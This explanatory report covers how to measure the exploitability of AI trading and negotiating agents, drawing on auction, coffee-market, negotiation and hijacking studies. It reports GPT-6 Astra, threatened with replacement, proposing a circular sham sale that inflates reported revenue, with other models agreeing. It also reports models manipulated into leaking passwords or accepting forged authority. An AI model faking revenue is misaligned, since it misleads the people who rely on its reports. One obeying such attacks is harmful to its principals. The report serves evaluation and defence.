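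In one auction, DeepSeek raised its own bid from 10 coins to 850 over 49 rounds in which nobody else bid. This resembles a money pump without an exploiter, since the agent kept raising the price of a card it might have won for 10. Müller and Müller caution that DeepSeek might have expected a competitor to return. An auction ends only when everyone passes in the same round. Two of the best players, both simple programs, also often raised their own bids.

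The researchers also measured how much players overpaid in the hidden-offer contests, where the two sides swap their money and the higher offer wins the animals. They divided the smallest offers that would have won by what the winners paid. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.34, so it paid its opponents nearly three times as much as necessary. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 0.4, so it overpaid less, but it won far fewer games. Overpaying for an animal that completes a valuable set can still be worthwhile.

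These figures measure play against a few fixed opponents, not exploitability. The models were also inexpensive and ran at low reasoning effort, so the results provide little evidence about the best current agents.

### Profits at another firm's expense

Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models in *CoffeeBench*, a simulated coffee trade with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. Each firm starts with $7,000 and is run by a separate agent that tries to maximise the firm's profit over 90 days. Each of the eight models in turn ran one roaster, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms.

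Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, an average of $15,925 over three runs, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $14,369. Claude Opus 5.5 made $5,577. Three of the eight models earned less than a simple program that followed fixed pricing rules, and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost $210. The table shows where the money went, in thousands of dollars.

| Model running the roaster | Roaster | Both farmers | Both retailers | All six firms |
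|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.9 | 3.1 | 22.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.4 | 10.5 | 26.0 | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6 | 10.4 | 35.8 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.2 | 8.8 | 21.9 | 29.5 |

Sonnet won partly by bargaining down its suppliers' prices. It offered farmers an average of 15% less than they asked, and kept doing so when they refused. The farmers lowered their prices, and Sonnet paid about $4 a kilogram while other models paid $5 to $7. Opus earned more revenue from coffee than Sonnet, but sold it so cheaply that much of the profit went to the retailers.

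The farmers also ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, with less reasoning effort, so a model can lose heavily to a copy of itself that reasons for longer. It's less clear that the farmers were irrational, because each had only two roasters to sell to. Sugiura and colleagues point out that the same tactic would work less well in a market with more buyers.

A second experiment, with 30-day runs, provides better evidence that strong models profit from weak ones. When a weaker model, Qwen3.8-Flash without reasoning, ran the other five firms, Sonnet's profit rose from $4,324 to $7,920 and Astra's from $3,046 to $7,437. Gemini's rose only from $1,122 to $1,168, so an agent must be fairly capable to profit from other agents' mistakes.

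The researchers then told both roasters that their boards would replace them if they missed a $20,000 revenue target. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Kimi K3.1 Pro and another copy of Astra each agreed in all three runs, while Sonnet refused every time. The coffee moves in a circle, as in a money pump, but neither roaster loses money to the other. The trade misleads anyone who relies on the reported revenue.

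The best current agents can therefore run a simulated business at a profit against capable competitors, although the best result was only about half of an optimistic estimate of what was possible. But none of the other firms in CoffeeBench was assigned to trick the roaster, so we can't tell from the results whether these models would do better than Claudius did against people in a newsroom who made up rules.

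### A program built to beat the pool

*Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) describes an agent designed to profit from how other players actually behave. It entered the GLEE Competition, where humans, language-model agents and simple programs play two-player games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion in ordinary language. The agent chose its moves by fixed rules and wrote its messages from templates, without using a language model during play.

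In the bargaining game, the players take turns proposing how to divide a pot that loses value each round. If the opponent will make the last offer, the first player's equilibrium share can be less than 40% of the pot. But earlier players in that position had often got half, so the program usually asked for at least that much. Early in a game it aimed for a payoff higher than 90% of past payoffs in the same position, then lowered its demands as the rounds passed.

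The researchers tested this by replaying 4,000 recorded games from each of three periods against simulated versions of the original opponents. Without the adjustments to the pool, the program's average rating fell by 274 to 330 points, or about 3.4 to 4.1 percentile points. A version that used only equilibrium reasoning lost about 2,000 points. Much of that loss depends on the model of how opponents would respond, but the version still lost 418 to 678 points in replays where recorded decisions fixed every response. These figures may be too high, since the replays showed twice the effect that live testing found for another rule change.

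In the negotiation game, the program often waited until the second-to-last round and then proposed a price that gave it nearly all the gains. Opponents accepted 670 of 738 such offers. As a seller in the persuasion game, it often told the truth early to build trust and lied near the end, when the buyer had little time to punish it.

The program played 117,280 games and finished with a rating of 2056, and an identical copy placed 26th of 71 entrants. It did best at persuasion and worst at negotiation, where its rating was 1938 even though its late offers were successful. The results don't show how exploitable language models in particular are, because the opponents included people and simple programs.

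### Four causes of loss

The same loss in the accounts can have several causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | Would a money pump or Dutch book detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent valuation | Denying discounts but granting equally costly refunds | Yes, if the tester can offer both |
| False belief planted by the other party | Cutting prices to zero because of an invented rule | No, because the action fits the belief |
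| Excessive willingness to please | Giving away a tungsten cube | Not if the agent values pleasing people more than the money |
| Poor bargaining | Selling a bike for $38 that could have fetched $65 | No, because the seller still gains from the deal |

These tests are designed to find only one of the four, inconsistent valuation. A customer who is refused $5 off but can get $5 back afterwards has found two prices for the same item. An agent that accepts whichever proposal arrives first, like the model that always picks the first option listed, has a similar weakness because the exploiter controls the order.

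An agent can be coherent even when it acts on a false belief that someone has planted. If a rule really had forbidden Claudius to charge for goods, setting the prices to zero would have been reasonable. However, an adversary who can change an agent's beliefs repeatedly can still use it as a money pump. The adversary could persuade a shopkeeper that a cube is worth $50 and buy it, then persuade the shopkeeper that the cube is worth $100 and sell it back. Both prices match what the shopkeeper believed at the time, so the remedy is to check customers' claims rather than to make the agent's preferences more consistent.

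Willingness to please is harder to classify. Anthropic suspects that Claudius made many of its mistakes because its training to be helpful led it to act like a friend who wants to be nice. An agent that cares about both profit and happy customers can have consistent preferences, and it may not count a gift as a loss, though the gift is a loss to the principal, who asked for a profit.

Claudius's losses on metal cubes could be classified in several ways. Suppose Claudius bought a cube for $100 and sold it for $80. Someone who controlled both the supplier and the customer could repeat this and collect $20 each time, which is a money pump if Claudius's only goal is profit. If Claudius hadn't checked the cost, showing it the cost should stop the losses. If it had checked and still sold at a loss to please the customer, it would need firmer instructions or a limit on discounts.

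An agent that bargains poorly still ends up better off than if it had made no deal, so its choices don't contradict each other. The loss can be detected only by comparing the agent's deal with what another agent could have got. The participants in Project Deal didn't notice the difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06.

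## Designing an exploitability score for a deployed agent

Claudius's giveaways, Haiku's low prices and GPT-5.5's poker losses can't be compared on one scale, because each involved a different kind of opponent and a different standard for what the agent should have kept. A company that wants to compare two purchasing agents, or one agent before and after an update, has to choose the type of opponent and the standard before testing. The general template still applies, but a deployed agent talks to strangers, may run in thousands of copies, and may meet the same attacker many times.

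### What the tester has to fix

The tester first decides which offers the adversary may make. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), negotiators make binding offers in a fixed format and put everything else in ordinary messages, so a program can calculate what each side gained without interpreting the conversation. The tester also has to set rules for the messages. Buyers routinely face sellers who exaggerate demand, but a seller who impersonates the company's finance director is committing fraud. A deployed agent may encounter both exaggeration and fraud, but they call for different remedies, so it makes sense to report them separately.

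The adversary is allowed to know the agent's strategy but not facts that the agent lacks. Rabinowicz points out that a bettor has to know an agent's probabilities to build a Dutch book, so if the bettor is to know no more than the agent, the agent must know its own probabilities too. A language model in one session has no access to its answers from other sessions, but the tester does. The tester can give the agent a record of its answers, or leave the record out and treat any loss as a fault of the whole system, including its missing memory.

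An agent's exploitability score can depend on how many attempts the adversary gets. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), one language model tried to make another break its instructions in 21 scenarios, for example by revealing a password or accepting a forged review score. After the first attempt in each contest, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had never failed in 315 contests each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed in 1%. With up to 15 attempts, the failure rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising when the test stopped. The study measured security failures rather than financial losses, but a seller who can approach an agent repeatedly has the same advantage.

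The score depends on what both the attacker and the defender can remember. In three of the scenarios, the attacker succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when it could see its earlier attempts and in none of 36 when it couldn't. In another comparison, letting the defender remember earlier rounds cut the attacker's successes from 31 of 54 to 17 of 54. The tester therefore has to say whether the score describes one session, a model that starts afresh each time, or a system with lasting memory.

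If many copies of a model are in use, a trick that works on one will probably work on others. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks word for word, the attacks worked 67% of the time against the same model but only 12% against the other two models. A company that runs a thousand copies of one agent should therefore expect its losses to be correlated.

The adversary should also be free to retrain after every defence, as the retrained attacks on Go programs showed. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a similar result for agents that read emails and files. CAISI tested a late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed attacks for the new model, and the best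 one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they hadn't used in developing it.

Agents that train only against a fixed adversary have the same weakness. In *Learning to Contest* (2026), agents share a resource, and a free-rider trains to exploit them. A score near 1 means that the free-rider gains little by free-riding. It scored 1.8 to 2.2 against agents trained against a fixed adversary, and about 1.2 to 1.5 against agents whose adversary had kept learning.

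Finally, the baseline has to be achievable for the agent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* compares its agents with rational negotiators who don't know each other's private information. Such negotiators sometimes need a second round to reach a deal, and they lose 3.6% of the available value to the delay. The language models lost 33.8%. Only about 30 points of that loss were avoidable, but a baseline that assumed perfect knowledge would count all of it as a fault.

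### Exact values, lower bounds and guarantees in the limit

An exact exploitability score is the most that any permitted adversary could gain. A linear program can compute it for a list of stated probabilities, and an exhaustive search can compute it for a small game. The score is exact only for the questions or game tested, so a model that passes might still fail on a question outside the test.

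The most that any adversary found so far has gained is a lower bound on an agent's exploitability. Local best response and the attacks on KataGo give lower bounds. Nearly every test of an agent that negotiates in ordinary language will too, because nobody can search every conversation.

Logical induction and the standard poker solver both have guarantees in the limit, meaning that losses or errors will eventually come under control. Such a guarantee can be a good reason to choose a method, but a company can't use it to work out how much its agent might lose in the next week.

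Failed attacks don't give a company what it would most like to have, an upper bound on exploitability. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail 300 times in a row about one time in 20. Another 300 attempts at the same odds would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation covers only attacks like those already tried, and a better attack might work the first time.

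CAISI repeated attacks on five tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt on every task had succeeded independently with probability 57%, the rate would have risen to almost 100%. The smaller rise suggests that some tasks were much harder to attack than others.

An attack may also fail because the attacker is weak. The exploiter that Timbers and colleagues trained against a chess program probably never won a game, and so had no wins to learn from. A language model used as the attacker may also refuse to write the attack. Jain and colleagues therefore recommend adding human testers, who can try strategies that the models have learned to refuse.

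Close imitation of a good player does not give an upper bound on exploitability either. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) studies agents that learn by copying experts who play an equilibrium. If the average copying error is small, the loss in average performance is also small, by a formula that holds for every game. No such formula exists for exploitability, so any bound depends on the particular game. An agent might copy the experts perfectly in the situations they usually meet, but an adversary can steer it into others, where it may play badly.

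In practice, the most dependable upper bounds come from limits outside the agent. If the company's payment software won't release more than $3,000, no seller can take more than that in cash, however persuasive it is.

### A worked scorecard

The following example uses invented numbers throughout. A company gives its purchasing agent a fixed budget of $3,000 for each test, under these rules.

| Choice | Setting |
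|---|---|
| Permitted offers | Binding offers in a fixed format; messages may exaggerate but may not impersonate anyone or contain hidden instructions |
| Adversary's information | The agent's past behaviour and all public prices; one seller also knows the condition of its goods |
| Computing and attempts | 10,000 practice negotiations for the trained seller, followed by 200 scored ones |
| After a defence | The seller may practise again against the new version |
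| Baseline | The best average result for a buyer who knows only what the agent knows |
| Unit tested | One model, with a new session for every question or negotiation and no shared record |

**The consistency bettor.** The agent can protect the company against delays by trading tickets that pay out according to when a shipment arrives. In separate sessions, it gives a probability of 0.50 that the shipment will arrive this week, 0.32 that it will arrive next week, and 0.70 that it will arrive in either week. To match the first two, the last figure should be 0.82. The bettor sells the agent a $1,000 ticket on each week, for $500 and $320, and buys a $1,000 ticket on "either week" from it for $700. The payouts cancel no matter when the shipment arrives, so the agent loses $120. The stakes total $3,000, so the loss is 4 cents per dollar staked, the most that any bets on these three answers can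 guarantee.

**The trained seller.** The agent needs 30 chairs. Each is worth $120 to the company, and any supplier will sell them at the listed price of $80, so buying at that price would leave the company $1,200 better off. After its practice negotiations, the seller gets the agent to pay an average of $95 per chair by insisting that stocks are running out. The company still gains $750, but that is $450 less than it could have gained, or 15 cents per dollar of the budget.

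**The better-informed seller** offers ten used laptops for $2,500, knowing that they are faulty. They are worth $3,500 to the company if sound and $500 if faulty. The agent can read company records showing that nine in ten lots offered on these terms are sound. An independent inspection costs $100, but the agent skips it, buys the laptops and loses $2,000, or 67 cents per dollar of the budget.

Most of that last loss doesn't count against the agent's rationality, because the agent couldn't have known that this lot was faulty. Given the records, buying without an inspection gains the company an average of

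0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $2,000 = $700

An agent that pays for an inspection and buys only sound lots gains an average of

0.9 × $1,000 − $100 = $800

Skipping the inspection was therefore a mistake worth $100 on average. The rest of the $2,000 reflects bad luck and the seller's private information.

| Adversary | Loss in the test | Loss per dollar of budget | Part that counts against the agent | Kind of result |
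|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency bettor | $120 | 4 cents | 4 cents | Exact, for these three answers |
| Trained seller | $450 | 15 cents | 15 cents | Lower bound on the average loss |
| Better-informed seller | $2,000 | 67 cents | 3.3 cents | Exact for this decision, if the records are right |

The trained seller's whole gain counts toward the score, because the seller had no private information about chairs and the agent could see the listed price. Practice had only taught the seller how the agent responds to pressure. A money-pump test would miss this loss, as it would miss the loss on the bike that Haiku sold too cheaply, because the company still ended up $750 ahead.

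The score also depends on the denominator. The $450 is 15% of the budget, but 37.5% of the $1,200 the company could have gained. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) scores strategies that language models propose in small games. It divides exploitability by twice the gap between the game's highest and lowest payoffs, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. But adding one disastrous option that neither player would choose could make that gap ten times as wide and cut the score to a tenth. The fixed budget avoids this problem because no seller can change it.

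A score per dollar also leaves out scale. If a thousand copies of the agent buy chairs from the trained seller, the company loses $450,000, but the score is still 15 cents per dollar. Software that blocks any chair priced above $85 would guarantee an overpayment of at most $5 a chair, or $150 per order. The agent could still lose a lot by failing to buy.

### False passes and false failures

An agent that refuses every trade can't overpay or lose money to a bettor, so it gets a perfect score if losses are measured from the money it started with. It scores badly against the baseline in the worked example, because the company goes without chairs that would have brought it $1,200 and laptops that would have brought it $800 on average. The agent loses 40 cents per dollar of budget in the chair test and 27 cents in the laptop test, far more than the agent that the sellers exploited. In poker,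 a player who folds every hand still loses money to the blinds. A market usually has no such charge, so the tester has to include the cost of doing nothing in the score.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) states that published evaluations rarely report how often a defence blocks legitimate behaviour. A defence that stops 95% of attacks but flags 40% of legitimate actions would be impractical. Jain and colleagues did check this in a competition for defence software, where the median team's entry gave a helpful answer to 96.6% of ordinary requests on the first attempt.

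Other agents pass because the test covers too little. The dogmatic forecaster passes every Dutch book test, and an agent with circular preferences passes a money-pump test if nobody offers it the right goods. Andrews suggests having a second model write new choice problems based on the first model's earlier results, which would make such gaps easier to spot.

False failures happen when the tester counts a loss that a rational agent would also have suffered. The clearest case is losing to someone who knows more. If inspections hadn't been available, the laptop buyer would have bought some bad lots even with perfect judgement. This excuse weakens with repetition, because an agent buying a third faulty lot from the same seller already has evidence about that seller, and the baseline should reflect it.

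An adversary can be well informed and still weak. Cosentino and colleagues found that negotiating agents often failed to profit from knowing what the other side wanted. If a test uses a language model as the informed seller, a small loss by the agent being tested may only show that the seller failed to use its information well.

Prices that look inconsistent can also be reasonable. An agent might pay $200 for a printer, $50 for a cartridge that fits a different printer, and $300 for a printer with a cartridge that fits. Rabinowicz's example is cutlery, where a knife and fork together are more useful than two knives, even though a knife by itself is more useful than a fork. To measure inconsistency, a tester should therefore use bets whose payouts cancel in money, or trades that return the agent to exactly the goods it started with.

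### Adversaries that wreck the deal

Buying chairs isn't a zero-sum game, because both sides can gain from a sale. An adversary whose only goal is to make the buyer lose may therefore ruin the deal even though it loses too. Every buyer does badly against such an adversary, so we learn nothing about any particular buyer from the result. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-sabotage and proposes a way to prevent it.

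Suppose two agents in a building each head for the north or south exit. Each earns a point if they meet and nothing if they don't. One of them can also set off the fire alarm, which takes a point from each. An adversary that wants the other agent to score badly will always set off the alarm, and the other agent can do nothing about it.

Lauffer and colleagues add the rule that the adversary's strategy must be a best response to some possible partner. Setting off the alarm is never a best response, so the rule forbids it. If the agent always goes north, the adversary can still go south, because that would be the best response to a partner who went south. This exposes a weakness that the agent can fix by choosing an exit at random, which secures half a point on average against any adversary that obeys the rule. In zero-sum games, the rule doesn't weaken the attacker, because the most damaging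 reply to an agent is also the adversary's best response.

Rational Policy Gradient is their method for training such adversaries.

1. Give the adversary a separate training partner, called a manipulator.
2. Train the adversary to earn as much as it can for itself with the manipulator.
3. Train the manipulator to behave in ways that will teach the adversary habits that hurt the agent under test. To do this, the manipulator calculates how its own play will change the adversary's next learning steps.
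4. Discard the manipulator and pair the adversary with the agent under test.

The adversary also practises a little with the agent under test, so that it doesn't do badly merely because that agent is unfamiliar.

The researchers tried this in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A cook trained with copies of itself scored 240 when paired with a copy, but only 4.6 with the rational adversary. The cook had learned to expect its partner to move clockwise around it. An ordinary adversary in this game wrecks the work, but the rational adversary moved counterclockwise, which is just as sensible with a partner who does the same, and the two cooks blocked each other.

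In another game, two agents collect coloured coins and score if the coins match. Lauffer and colleagues attacked several trained agents with three adversaries. The first had no rationality rule. The second obeyed the rule and tried to minimise the agent's score. The third also obeyed the rule, but looked for behaviour that a different agent could handle well and the agent under test could not.

| Agent's training | Score in training | No rule | Rule, lowest score | Rule, avoidable loss |
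|---|---|---|---|---|
| With copies of itself | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against a rational adversary | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational adversary seeking avoidable losses | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Without the rule, every agent scored zero, so the scores were no use for comparing them. The agent trained with copies of itself looked almost perfectly safe against the adversary seeking the lowest score but did very badly against the one seeking avoidable losses. A tester who ran only the first attack would have been badly misled. The agent in the last row lost little of its training score and did well against both adversaries.

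The rule still allows some harmful behaviour. In the game of chicken, a player who presses ahead gains 1 from a partner who yields, but both lose 10 if neither yields. The rule allows pressing ahead even against a partner who won't yield, because it is a best response to a partner who does. The adversaries in the study always pressed ahead, and the agents learned to yield and lose 1.

A seller who rejects every offer can satisfy the rule too, because rejecting everything is a best response to a buyer who never offers enough to cover the seller's costs. If the score counts only avoidable losses, the failed sale doesn't count against any buyer, because no buyer could have made a deal with that seller. The training method also isn't proven to produce truly rational adversaries, and it runs several times slower than ordinary training.

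Leaving saboteurs out of the score makes sense when the aim is to judge the agent's decisions. A company that wants to know how much money it could lose should test for sabotage separately, since a competitor or vandal might be willing to spend money to harm it.

### One number or several

A single number has practical advantages. A buyer can compare two products with it, and a regulator can set a limit. If the tester fixes the formula in advance, a developer can't pick whichever result looks best afterwards. Training also needs a single figure to improve. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, trained two small language models to maximise

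payoff − λₑ × exploitability − λ꜀ × collusion − λₓ × harm to outsiders

where the λs are weights. They estimated exploitability as the average advantage that a fixed pool of hostile opponents gained over a stated fair payoff, such as an equal split in a negotiation. At their best, both models reduced this to zero in Kuhn poker.

Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures the advantage of their pool, not the true worst case. The score can also hide a weakness, because the average could be zero when one opponent wins 0.2 chips per hand and another loses 0.2. Arumugam and colleagues also used their judgement to set the weight on exploitability at 1.2 for auctions and 3.0 for negotiations, and different weights could change which of two agents looks better overall.

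Averages over tasks have the same problem. In a larger follow-up by Jain and colleagues, the attacker got a protected password out of Claude Opus 4.6 in 38 of 60 contests and out of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12. When the attacker forged evidence of authority to get a paper accepted, it never succeeded against Opus but fooled Gemini 47 times. These results favor Gemini for a company whose agent handles passwords and Opus for a journal that screens submissions, but an average over the two tasks would hide that difference.

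A fix can be just as specific. When the researchers told the models to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70. The forged evidence stopped working completely, while the password leaks stayed at 18 of 45.

For these reasons, the headline figure should be the largest loss that counts against the agent rather than an average, with the separate results beside it. In the worked example, the headline figure would be 15 cents per dollar. Averaging the three losses that count would give about 7 cents. Taking the largest loss of any kind would give 67 cents and penalize the agent mainly for its bad luck with the laptops.

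The headline score also needs a measure of ordinary performance next to it, because a tough negotiator can lose deals. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tested buyers against a seller that begged for a better price. The buyer trained for negotiation scored 0.70 for how far it bargained the price down, compared with 0.42 for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning. But it closed only 77% of its deals, while GPT-5.4 closed 89%. The trained buyer is the better choice if another seller is easy to find. If a missed purchase would stop a production line, the company may prefer GPT-5.4, which pays more but closes more deals.
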